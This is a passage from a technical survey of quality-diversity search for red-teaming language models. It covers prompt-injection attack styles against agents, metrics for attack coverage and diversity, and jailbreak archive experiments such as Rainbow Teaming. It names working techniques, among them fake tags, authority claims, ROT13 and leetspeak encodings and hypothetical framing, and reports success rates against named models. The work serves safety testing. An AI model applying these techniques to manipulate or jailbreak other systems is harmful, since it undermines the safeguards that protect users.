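- 30 × 131 sub-techniques = 3,930 cells

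Testing one candidate per cell ten times would take 1,800, 10,200 or 39,300 agent runs, before the search had improved anything.

Some combinations may also make little sense. ASPIRE starts by pairing a payload goal with a related source, such as a calendar change with a calendar entry, and its exploring component tries unrelated sources mainly after the related one has failed twice. This reduces the number of runs, but the search may find cross-application weaknesses late or not at all.

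A reasonable compromise is to use a fixed list of attack styles and derive the payload goals and host contexts from the agent being tested. Styles exploit behaviors that many language models share, while goals and contexts depend on the tools a developer has connected. If the categories are broad classes, the grid stays small enough to search, and style results can still be compared between agents.

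### The style requested and the style shown

A program may prompt for a fake error message but get a polite request with an error code attached, or a plain command. The attack then has an intended label, the style the program prompted for, and an observed label, the style a reader finds in the text.

ASPIRE plans tests by intended style. Its prompt instructs the writing model to keep to the requested method. Its evaluator checks whether the injection caused the harm and where the attempt stalled, but isn't instructed to check whether the text shows the requested style. AUTOPI also requests one sub-technique at a time, but Damianakis and Psounis label successful texts afterwards without using the requested sub-technique. They label texts from rival attackers the same way, so the attackers can be compared even though the rivals never used PIAtlas.

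Labels diverge partly because language models don't always follow instructions and partly because revision changes a text. When AUTOPI's judge reports that an injection looked out of place, the next version must read as ordinary content while keeping its style. ASPIRE bans commands to ignore earlier instructions, as well as several kinds of urgent banner, whichever method it has requested. Both rules push different styles towards the same quiet business prose. Some of the divergence will also be labelling error, since the model and the human reader often disagreed about techniques.

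Filing an injection by its intended style can send a developer after the wrong weakness, such as encoded text when the agent obeyed a plain command. Filing by observed style avoids this, but a cell may then stay empty because the writing model rarely produces that style rather than because the agent resists it. Recording both labels would separate these explanations. If a program asked for encoded text 50 times and only 3 candidates were encoded, the cell is empty mostly because the model failed to write such text.

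### Attacks that mix styles

MAP-Elites puts each attack in one cell, but PIAtlas labels stretches of text, and one attack can contain several such stretches. AgentDojo's standard injection has a tag marking it as an important notice, prose written as if by the user, and an extra step for the user's task. It therefore falls under structural spoofing, social engineering and instruction manipulation at once.

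One way to sort an injection that combines several styles is to choose its main style, which keeps the grid simple but makes the label depend on judgement. Another is to give every combination its own cell. Six classes allow 63 combinations, of which 41 occur in the benchmark templates. At the level of techniques, the same templates contain 631 different combinations of labels, far too many for most search budgets.

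An archive could also enter the attack in every cell whose style it shows. Suppose the AgentDojo injection works in 8 of 10 runs and the current elite for social engineering, a simple claim of authority, works in 5. The injection would replace that elite and also fill two other cells, so three elites would be copies of one text. Coverage would rise by up to two cells, because the social engineering cell already had a working attack, even though only one of the styles may account for the injection's success. This rule also favours attackers that write long texts. On one small benchmark, Damianakis and Psounis found that a rival attacker combined about five techniques per successful attack, while AUTOPI combined fewer than two.

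A tester could find out which styles matter by removing one at a time and rerunning the agent. If the injection still works in 8 of 10 runs without the fake tag, it is weak evidence of a structural spoofing weakness. If it works in only 1 of 10 without the claim to be the user, it belongs in the social engineering cell. PIAtlas labels include the words that justify them, which makes the passages to remove easier to find, but three removals at ten runs each would add 30 agent runs for every mixed elite. Two styles may also work only in combination. Removing either one would then stop the attack, and neither single-style cell would describe it correctly.

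## How coverage and diversity are measured

A search produces a set of successful attacks labeled by style, payload goal and host context, which the tester has to summarize in a few numbers. Some metrics count the categories that contain a success. Others measure how evenly the successes are spread across categories, or how much the attacks differ from one another. The choice of metric can change which of two attackers ranks higher.

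### Filled cells and QD-score

For a MAP-Elites archive, the simplest measure is the share of cells filled:

share filled = (cells with an elite) / (all cells)

The share of cells filled rises only when the search puts an attack into an empty cell, not when it strengthens an existing elite. In the example grid of three attack styles and two payload goals, the elites had 3, 1, 8, 2 and 1 successes in ten runs each and one cell stayed empty, so the share filled is 5/6, or 83%. Many papers call this figure coverage, though it also counts cells whose elite has never succeeded.

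The QD-score adds up the fitness of the elites:

QD-score = Σ f(x_z), summed over the filled cells z, where x_z is the elite of cell z

The example grid scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 out of a possible 6. A search can raise its QD-score by filling a new cell or by improving an old elite, and the total alone doesn't show which happened. A grid with one elite that always works, one that works half the time and four empty cells also scores 1.5.

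*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for jailbreaks. Against Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, a set of seed prompts filled 32% of the grid and scored 34.8. A model fine-tuned to write such prompts filled 57% but scored only 31.7. Dividing each score by the share filled shows that the fine-tuned model's elites were about half as strong on average. Fitness here is a judge model's confidence that the response is unsafe, so a fitness of 0.5 can mean that the response is borderline every time, rather than that the attack works half the time.

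### Distinct vulnerabilities and technique coverage

He and colleagues count combinations of payload goal, attack style and host context, their triple (C, M, E):

unique vulnerabilities = number of different (C, M, E) with at least one successful test

Any new combination of goal, style and context raises the count. One style that works for six payload goals in four host contexts counts as 24 vulnerabilities, the same as 24 attacks with nothing in common. He et al. therefore also report how many different goals, styles and contexts occur among the successes. In the example these would be 6, 1 and 4, which shows that every success used the same style. The number of tests should also be reported with the count, because it limits how high the count can go. An ASPIRE run has eight rounds of at most 16 tests, so it can't find more than 128 vulnerabilities however weak the agent is.

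Technique coverage, the main measure in AUTOPI, has a fixed list T of attack styles as its denominator:

technique coverage = (styles in T that appear in at least one successful injection) / (styles in T)

Damianakis and Psounis calculate coverage separately for the classes, techniques and sub-techniques of PIAtlas. An attacker's coverage rises the first time a style works, but not when the attacker repeats it. A successful injection that mixes styles counts toward each of them.

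### A worked example: four styles, two attackers

Suppose a list has four attack styles, and each successful attack is labeled with exactly one. Attacker A has 20 successes, 17 with one style and one with each of the other three. Attacker B has 8 successes, two with each style.

| Measure | A (17, 1, 1, 1) | B (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Styles covered | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Normalised Shannon entropy | 0.42 | 1.00 |
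| Gini-Simpson index | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Mean Jaccard distance | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Vendi score, counting only shared style as similarity | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Average number of styles in a random 8 successes | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Coverage can't separate the two attackers, although A has almost collapsed onto one style. Shannon entropy can. Let p_k be the share of successes in category k, and K the number of categories:

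H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

For A, the main style contributes 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 and each of the three rare styles contributes 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150. The sum is 0.588, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives 0.42. The result is 0 when every success has the same style and 1 when all styles are equally common.

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random have different styles:

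D = 1 − Σ p_k²

A gets 1 − (0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025) = 0.27. B's 0.75 is the highest possible value for four styles, because the maximum is 1 − 1/K. With few successes, the formula understates variety, since the same success can be drawn twice. He and colleagues correct for this by drawing the second success from those that remain:

D′ = 1 − Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_k is the number of successes in category k and N is the total. The correction moves A to 0.28 and B to 0.86.

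He et al. report both entropy and the Gini-Simpson index because the two weigh rare styles differently. Suppose one attacker's successes split 10, 10, 0, 0 across four styles and another's split 14, 2, 2, 2. The second attacker scores higher on entropy, 0.68 to 0.50, because it found all four styles. The first scores slightly higher on Gini-Simpson, 0.50 to 0.48, because the second relies so heavily on one style.

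Both indices can also measure the diversity of payload goals, which may be limited even when the raw count of vulnerabilities is high. ASPIRE's largest reported set contained 96 unique vulnerabilities, with a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 for payload goals, about what four equally common types of goal would give. The 96 vulnerabilities are distinct combinations, but they lead to only a few common kinds of harm.

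### How far apart the attacks are

Real injections often have several style labels. The Jaccard distance compares two sets of labels, and the mean Jaccard distance averages it over every pair of successes:

J = average over pairs i, j of 1 − |L_i ∩ L_j| / |L_i ∪ L_j|

L_i is the set of labels on success i. If one injection is labelled authority claim and fake tool result, and another is labelled authority claim and encoding, they share one of three labels, so their distance is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If every success has one label, the distance is 0 or 1 and the average equals the corrected Gini-Simpson index, which is why the table gives 0.28 and 0.86. The measure gives higher scores to attackers whose texts have few labels, because small sets overlap less. It also weights all labels equally, so if the authority claim alone made both injections succeed, 0.67 overstates how much they differ.

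Embedding distance needs no labels. An encoder turns each text into a vector x_i, and the tester averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

d = average over pairs i, j of 1 − cos(x_i, x_j)

Damianakis and Psounis replace the payload goal, including any names and addresses in it, with placeholders before encoding, so that the distance between texts reflects how they are built. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores the diversity of indirect injections and of their styles separately. One version of its attacker scored 0.21 for the attacks and 0.56 ± 0.15 for their styles. The paper also prints sample attacks for readers to judge, because diversity is hard to measure.

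An average distance has a ceiling. With m equally large groups of attacks, identical within a group and wholly unlike across groups, the average over all pairs is 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 groups to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles in this case. The tester builds a matrix K whose entry for attacks i and j is their similarity, from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of attacks n. The eigenvalues λ_i of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares:

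Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score is an effective number, so a score of 5 means that the set is as varied as five attacks with nothing in common. If similarity is 1 between attacks of the same style and 0 between attacks of different styles, the eigenvalues are each style's share of the set, so A scores exp(0.588) = 1.8 and B scores 4.

The Vendi score is also lower when features always occur together. Suppose four attacks use two styles and two payload goals, and the similarity between two attacks is 0.5 for a shared style plus 0.5 for a shared goal. If each style has its own goal, the set consists of two pairs of duplicates and its Vendi score is 2. If the set has all four combinations of style and goal, its score is 2.8. The average distance between attacks is the same in both sets.

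*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that controls how much rare items count. It recommends a low order, between 0.1 and 0.5, for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. For attacker A, order 0.1 gives 3.7, close to a plain count of styles, while infinite order gives 1.2 because it depends only on the largest group. A paper that reports a Vendi score should state the order as well as the encoder. Friedman and Dieng also say that the score needs a separate measure of quality. Varied failed attacks can have a high Vendi score, so the tester should calculate it over successful attacks only.

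### Shared words and surface edits

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares a text with reference texts by the proportion of its word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the references. Self-BLEU scores each attack with the others as references and takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(x_i, all other attacks)

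A lower score means more variety.

Changing the case of a few words is enough to give two otherwise identical sentences a low BLEU score. "The meeting moved to noon" and "THE meeting MOVED to NOON" share two of five words and no sequence of two words. BLEU multiplies the proportions of matching sequences of each length, so a single zero brings the score to zero unless the software smooths the result or ignores case. The two sentences mean the same thing to a language model. Converting everything to lower case fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when words are replaced with synonyms.

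Irrelevant text also inflates diversity scores based on embeddings. Suppose an encoder represents a text as an equal mix of its parts, and unrelated parts point in perpendicular directions. If ten copies of one injection each start with a different random question, the similarity between any two copies falls from 1 to 0.5, and the Vendi score rises from 1 to about 5.3, though there is still only one attack. Real encoders don't mix parts so neatly, but *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that trained attackers learn both tricks when rewarded for variety. A judge model also rated the padded attacks as almost unrelated.

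Style labels are harder to inflate this way, because neither edit changes the injection's persuasion style. Adding more styles to an injection that already works can still inflate them.

Diversity can also be measured from the agent's actions. *T-MAP* (2026), a MAP-Elites attacker that sends harmful requests directly to tool-using agents, notes that an attacker could fill an archive by applying many styles to the same series of tool calls. It therefore counts the different tool-call sequences that fully achieve a harmful goal. A baseline that wrote one prompt per cell averaged 1.2 such sequences, and an evolutionary baseline modelled on Rainbow Teaming averaged 12.8. Embedding similarity was 0.52 for both, and Self-BLEU ranked the evolutionary baseline as less varied. The sequence count doesn't depend on wording, but adding a harmless call creates a new sequence, and two styles that lead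 to the same calls count once.

### Errors in counting successes

Coverage grows with the number of successes, so an attacker that breaks more scenarios has more chances to hit a rare style. The repair is to compare attackers at the same number of successes, k. For attacks with one label each, the expected number of styles among k randomly chosen successes is

Σ_c [1 − C(N − n_c, k) / C(N, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and n_c is the number of successes with style c. For attacker A and k = 8, the main style always appears because there are only three successes of other styles. Each rare style appears with a chance of 8/20, which gives 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2.

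Damianakis and Psounis set k to the smallest number of successes that any attacker had, and AUTOPI kept its lead on AgentDojo under this rule. The weakest attacker's total therefore limits the sample size for every attacker. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted most attacks, each attacker broke only four to six scenarios, too few to say much about variety. Equal samples can also leave out real weaknesses: a sample of eight usually misses at least one of A's three rare styles, all of which a developer would want to fix. The full count belongs in the report next to the equal-sample figure.

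A single lucky success can fill a cell. If every text for a cell works in 2% of runs, 50 attempts produce at least one success 64% of the time. The tester can rerun the winning text ten times and require, for example, three successes, which a 2% attack achieves less than once in a thousand tries. But an attack that works in 20% of runs would fail that test about two times in three, and it would still be useful to an outsider who can send many emails. Publishing the success rate for each cell is therefore better than reporting only whether it passed a threshold. Rerunning the same text also reveals little when the model always picks its most likely next word, as one of AUTOPI's targets did, because the result is nearly the same every time. The tester has to vary the user's request or the surrounding document instead.

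A related error is to count a cell as filled when its attack barely works. In T-MAP's tests, the agent refused 23% of the evolutionary baseline's elites and fully carried out 33%. The rest ended in errors or partial success. A tester who counts every attack the agent didn't refuse would report 77% of cells as filled, more than twice the share where the attack achieved its goal. Reporting the share of cells that reach each of several fitness levels fixes most of this. For injections, the benchmark's own checker should decide whether an attack reaches the top level. The tester must still decide how to treat partial successes, some of which need only one revision to work.

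A search that stops at its first success misses styles that would have worked later. If it tries six styles in a fixed order and the first works in every scenario, it reports one style out of six, even if all six work. AUTOPI stops this way to save money and tries most obfuscation styles near the end, so its obfuscation figures are probably too low. Letting the search use its whole budget would remove the problem, but AUTOPI's longer search on AgentDojo would then need up to about 500,000 agent runs instead of the 305,000 it made. Shuffling the order for each scenario takes fewer runs and keeps the same styles from always being tried first, but it still records only one success per scenario. Using the whole budget on a random sample of scenarios would show what early stopping misses in the rest, although the easiest scenarios would then supply most of the styles.

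### Errors in the categories and labels

A coverage figure depends on the taxonomy and the level at which its categories are counted. AUTOPI's successes against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, covered all six classes (100%), 31 of 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of 132 sub-techniques (59%). Entropy also depends on the list of categories. An attacker with ten successes in each of two styles scores 1.0 if K counts only the styles that succeeded, 0.5 if the list has four styles and 0.20 if it has 34. Naming the level and version of the list makes figures comparable within one taxonomy, but it doesn't show which level matches the agent's real weaknesses. Adding entries to the list also lowers every old score, even if the attacks haven't changed.

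Language models make labelling errors, and coverage magnifies them because one wrong label is enough to fill a category. If a labeller wrongly sees a style in 1% of texts, the chance that it wrongly credits that style at least once in 200 successful attacks is 87%. With three independent labellers and a majority vote, the chance falls to about 6%. Damianakis and Psounis have Claude Opus 5.5 label each text in three separate calls and count a label if at least two calls agree. When there are only a few successes, they require all three to agree.

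Errors from one model are not independent, so requiring agreement helps less than it would if they were. In T-MAP, the judge's success grades on 96 attacks had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.97 with those of three other models but only 0.83 with those of human annotators. This hints at how much models have in common, though some of the gap may come from inconsistency among the humans. Requiring agreement also makes the labellers miss more styles. The texts that reach the labeller may also be a biased sample. A safety filter blocked 5% of AUTOPI's labelling calls, which removed 10% of one rival attacker's broken scenarios from the count on AgentDojo and so may have lowered that attacker's coverage.

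An attacker built on a taxonomy has an advantage when the tester scores it on the same taxonomy. AUTOPI asks for one text per PIAtlas sub-technique and then counts PIAtlas sub-techniques. Wang and colleagues reward their attackers for landing in the cells of a grid and measure coverage on that grid. Blind labelling, in which the labeller sees only the text, reduces this advantage because a requested style counts only if it is visible in the text.

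The labeller still uses the definitions that guided the attacker, so a rival would get no credit for finding a trick that PIAtlas doesn't distinguish. Embedding distance and the Vendi score provide a check that doesn't use the taxonomy, but they bring back the problem of surface edits, and their results can depend on the encoder. In one of AUTOPI's comparisons, changing the encoder changed which attacker looked most varied. Scoring every attacker on a second taxonomy that none of them used during the search would be a more direct test. Damianakis and Psounis leave runs with other taxonomies to future work.

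## Experiments on jailbreak archives: Rainbow Teaming and its successors

Quality-diversity search was first applied to language-model security in work on jailbreaks. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming, which later systems copied, modified and used as a baseline. They tested stepping stones directly by comparing breeding across cells with breeding inside each cell.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills its grid

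The grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings or claims of authority. That makes 100 cells. The search needs no starting collection, because Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, writes the first prompts for each risk category and rewrites them in the attack styles. Each later iteration has six steps:

1. Draw a parent prompt from the archive, with equal chances for all.
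2. Draw a target cell, favouring cells whose elite has low fitness.
3. Have the language model rewrite the parent twice, first for the target's risk category and then for its attack style.
4. Discard the candidate if it is too similar to its parent (a BLEU score above 0.6).
5. Send the candidate to the target model and ask a judge model which response is more unsafe, the new one or the one that the cell's elite drew.
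6. Keep the winner in the cell.

Fitness in step 2 is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. It affects which cell the search picks but not which prompt survives. If a cell's weight is exp(−fitness / 0.1), which fits the paper's temperature setting and its stated preference for low fitness, the search picks a cell with fitness 0.2 about 1,100 times as often as a cell with fitness 0.9. Rainbow Teaming therefore makes few attempts on cells it has already solved, but it keeps trying any cell that can't be broken.

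The judge, another copy of Llama 2 70B, receives only the two responses. It votes several times with the order swapped, because language models tend to favour one position. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because earlier research had found that comparisons agree better with human judgement, and because no candidate can beat an elite that already has the maximum score.

Each iteration calls the rewriting model twice, the target once and the judge four times, and a run has 2,000 iterations. Each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so one run generates at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

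### Success rates on models from 2023 and 2024

The reported attack success rate is the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe response. Since the archive holds one prompt per cell, the rate is closer to a measure of grid coverage than to a success rate per attempt.

With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the attack success rate was about 92% for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no safer, and the rate for the 70-billion-parameter model ended at 90% or more. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate for Llama 2-chat 7B to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages only show how well the method worked against models of its time.

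To check the evaluators, four of the paper's authors labelled 100 responses. They agreed with each other 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. The two models were therefore about as reliable as a second person, but people called 70% of the sample unsafe and GPT-4 66%, so two raters guessing at those rates would agree 56% of the time. In a separate experiment on cyberattack requests, an automatic evaluator marked every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

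Attacks succeeded far less often when they had to elicit a specific harmful behaviour, as in JailbreakBench, which lists 100 of them. Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to write 1,000 prompts for these behaviours and tried each prompt four times. The benchmark's own classifier found 8 successes covering 7 behaviours, while Llama Guard found 66 covering 41. PAIR, an attacker that refines prompts for one behaviour at a time, used the same rewriting model and twice as many prompts, and got 1 success under the benchmark's classifier and 14 under Llama Guard. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but its success count was about eight times higher under Llama Guard than under the benchmark's classifier.

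The gap between 92% and these results exists because a search in a broad category such as fraud can settle on any request the model happens to answer, while an attacker who wants one particular answer cannot.

### Removing parts of the algorithm

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether stepping stones help by changing where candidates come from. One variant generated every prompt from scratch, without the archive, and another rewrote each parent only within its own cell. Over three runs against Llama 2-chat 7B, the full algorithm outperformed both.

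The paper plots this result without giving numbers, but it does give them for a parallel experiment on trivia, which searched for questions that a small model answers worse than a large one. Generating new questions from those in the archive filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for writing questions from scratch, and mean fitness was 0.91 compared with 0.79. The questions also overlapped less in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60.

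This is the best evidence so far that elites in one cell help to fill another, but the comparison changed more than whether breeding crossed cells. The same-cell variant aimed each candidate at its parent's cell, and because the search draws parents uniformly, the variant also lost the bias towards weak cells. Some of the advantage credited to breeding across cells may come from that bias. Neither experiment included a single-objective search, and both measured how well the search filled the grid, not how strong its best attack became. They therefore leave open whether stepping stones also lead to a stronger best attack.

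Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search found a few highly effective prompts and reused them across cells with small edits. A grid alone therefore doesn't prevent mode collapse. Each cell still had its own label and a working attack, so a tester who looked only at the filled cells would have preferred this archive and missed that its attacks were near copies.

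The choice of judge also affected the results. When Llama Guard's score replaced the pairwise comparison, the archive did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, because the search had overfit to its scorer. The score-based search stopped improving once the scores reached 1.0, while the comparison-based search kept replacing elites.

### Archives on models they were not built for

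An archive might describe weaknesses that many models share or only those of the model that it was built against. Samvelyan and colleagues replayed each archive on the other models and counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was unsafe according to Llama Guard:

| Archive built against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
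| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, a prompt kept about half its success rate when transferred to another model. The result depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Prompts that broke the Llama models usually worked on weaker models, but almost nothing that broke Mistral worked on Llama 2. An archive built against an easy target is full and nearly useless for testing a hard one, because the search never had to go beyond the first attack that worked in each cell. Testers who search against a cheap substitute model will probably miss most of the attacks that would break the real one.

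### More prompts in each cell

Ruby Teaming, a later system from 2024, changed how the archive stores attacks by adding a memory cache as a third feature, according to Wang and colleagues. They group it with Rainbow Teaming as a method that searches for individual prompts rather than training a model to write them.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) dropped the rule of one elite per cell. It adds every candidate whose fitness exceeds 0.6, where fitness is a small judge model's probability that the response is unsafe. Scoring 20 new candidates takes 20 judgements, while comparing each of them with 50 stored prompts would take 1,000. Keeping several prompts per cell also preserves parents that a stronger prompt would have overwritten.

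After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, the archive held about 10,400 distinct prompts, compared with 100 in Rainbow Teaming's. For a fairer comparison, Dang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On one set of starting questions, 95.6% of these prompts succeeded against Ministral, compared with 54.4% of Rainbow Teaming's. On another set, against Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 89.0% and 2.8%. Both methods' prompts were about equally diverse in wording. On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, Dang and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.1% over 12 models, 3.9 percentage points above the rival attacker AutoDAN-Turbo.

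The gaps between RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming are hard to attribute to the archive. The rewriting model had 3 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the original experiments, and a weaker model may hurt Rainbow Teaming, which keeps one prompt per cell, more than RainbowPlus, which keeps many. RainbowPlus also writes 20 candidates per iteration, so it may have made more attempts in the same number of iterations. Its fitness is the kind of score that Rainbow Teaming's search exploited. Dang and colleagues used a larger classifier for the final evaluation, but it comes from the same Llama Guard family as the smaller judge and may make the same mistakes.

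The diversity figure covers only the reduced archive, which has one prompt per cell. The 10,400 prompts do not necessarily represent 10,400 different weaknesses, since they fill the same grid with about a hundred prompts per cell, and those in the same cell may differ only in wording.

### Training attackers to fill the cells

Wang and colleagues moved the grid into the training of the attacker. Their system, QDRT, fine-tunes several copies of GPT-2, a small language model, and gives each copy a share of the attack styles. At each step, a copy receives a risk category c and a style s and writes a prompt x, and the target replies with y. The reward is the average over replies of

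P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · P(unsafe | x, y)

The three factors are the judges' probabilities that the reply falls into the requested category, that the prompt has the requested style and that the reply is unsafe. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36, so a harmful reply gets a low reward when the prompt doesn't match the requested style. Rainbow Teaming has no such check on style. QDRT also stores past prompts in a MAP-Elites grid that can hold several in each cell, and trains the attackers on both these and new prompts. From time to time it reassigns the styles, giving each attacker the styles it writes most often.

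The comparison was with GFlowNets, a training method that seeks variety without using categories:

| Target | QD-score, GFlowNets | QD-score, QDRT | Coverage, GFlowNets | Coverage, QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 101.3 | 81% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.4 | 95.2 | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.3 | 129.6 | 79% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues state the gains as 22.13% in QD-score and 19.33% in coverage, but these are average differences in points. The relative gains are larger, about 25% for each. Dividing QD-score by coverage gives the average strength of the elites. On Llama and Gemma, this was slightly lower for QDRT than for GFlowNets, so the whole gain in QD-score on those models came from filling more cells.

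One control suggests that much of this coverage comes from naming the category and style in the instruction, and that further training adds the rest, along with some of the strength. A model fine-tuned to write prompts for a requested category and style, without reinforcement learning, filled 75%, 83% and 82% of the grid on the three targets, about as much as GFlowNets, but its elites were weaker on Llama and Gemma. The comparison with GFlowNets favours QDRT in one respect, because GFlowNets were trained without the grid used in the evaluation.

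### Species in place of a grid

Search by species groups similar prompts as they appear and lets each group evolve partly on its own, so the cells don't have to be chosen in advance.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, measure the distance between two prompts by giving 70% weight to their difference in meaning, computed with an encoder, and 30% to the difference in the toxicity profiles of the replies. Each species has a leader, its most successful prompt, and a new prompt joins a species if it is within a set distance of the leader. A species holds at most 25 prompts, and the search stops breeding from a species after seven generations without progress. Prompts that fit no species go into a reserve, where they can form new ones.

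The baseline was the same search without species, so this experiment comes closer than Rainbow Teaming's to testing whether variety raises the highest score. Over five runs against Llama 3.1 8B, the highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. Ordinary prompts didn't improve, and the 95th percentile was about 0.3 for both, so the gain was confined to the few highest-scoring prompts, which fits the stepping-stone argument.

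Five runs is a small sample, and because each prompt gets only one noisy score, the highest scores are likely to be partly luck. The paper also gives the highest score as 1.0 in one passage and 0.73 elsewhere. Shelar and Desell call the result preliminary and list a comparison with MAP-Elites as future work.

In the follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran each configuration ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run. They varied how the search measures similarity and how it forms species. One similarity measure compared embeddings, and another used a model that predicts whether one text implies the other. One grouping rule grouped prompts around leaders, and the other, DBSCAN, joined them through chains of neighbours. With DBSCAN, if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three can share a species even if A and C have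 little in common.

Implication combined with chaining produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics, while embeddings kept topics mostly apart. Chaining had the higher median fitness among the top 50 prompts, but the confidence intervals for the difference included zero, so the effect on success is uncertain. The variety of the best prompts fell during the search in every configuration. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species doesn't establish quality-diversity.

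### Two archives of strategy by encoding

Two studies by one researcher replace Rainbow Teaming's free-text attacks with combinations of a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical frame, and an encoding, such as Base64 or ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places. A template turns each combination into a prompt. The search can therefore never write an unreadable attack or mislabel one, but it can't find a technique that the templates don't contain.

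Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, crossed six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length to make 216 cells. Hypothetical framing in ROT13 worked against GPT-4o-mini. Direct requests in ROT13 worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash, as did a multi-turn frame in "leetspeak", which swaps letters for digits. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above ambiguous. Devstral, an open coding model without dedicated safety training, complied with every strategy. If these profiles are right, a single success rate would hide that each vendor has different weaknesses to fix.

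The measurements are too weak to establish that. The study judged responses with a list of refusal phrases, which misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50. Every attack used the same vague placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so a response could count as compliant without containing anything harmful. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, but many of the empty cells may have been unreachable, because templates around one fixed request can probably reach only some of the length ranges. The study doesn't compare MAP-Elites with any other search method, so simply trying all 36 strategy-encoding pairs might have found the same gaps.

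The second study uses a better judge and real requests. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) built archives against four generations of Google's Gemma models, using harm category instead of length as an archive dimension. Llama 3.1 8B judged each response for refusal and harm, and an attack succeeded only if the response was harmful and not a refusal. Mitra ran three independent searches of 200 generations each against every model.

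| Model | HarmBench prompts without search | Archive, harmful responses | Archive, any response but a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable in all three searches, though three searches per model are too few to produce a statistically significant difference. The models also differ in size and, from Gemma 3 on, in their ability to read images, so the cause is unknown. The archive also shows developers which categories still need work despite the overall fall in attack success. Cybercrime prompts succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4, while misinformation prompts still succeeded 53% of the time against Gemma 4.

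The last two columns show how much the definition of success matters. An earlier version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal, which gave rates two to three times as high. For archives replayed on other generations, it inflated the result 6 to 16 times. Harmful transfer was only 1.4% to 7.9%, far below the half that Rainbow Teaming's prompts kept. Rainbow Teaming's rule of counting the worst of four responses may explain part of the difference, and the fixed templates may explain another part. The stricter judge is not very reliable. A 70-billion-parameter model confirmed 34 of 46 responses that the small judge had called harmful, but overall agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement).

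### How much the archive adds over random generation

The Gemma archives beat the raw HarmBench prompts by 8 to 22 points, but this gap doesn't measure what MAP-Elites contributes, because each archive kept the best results of thousands of attempts while the raw prompts had one attempt each. A random generator with the same number of attempts would also have improved on the raw prompts. None of the jailbreak studies so far includes exactly that control, although Rainbow Teaming's variant that writes prompts from scratch comes close.

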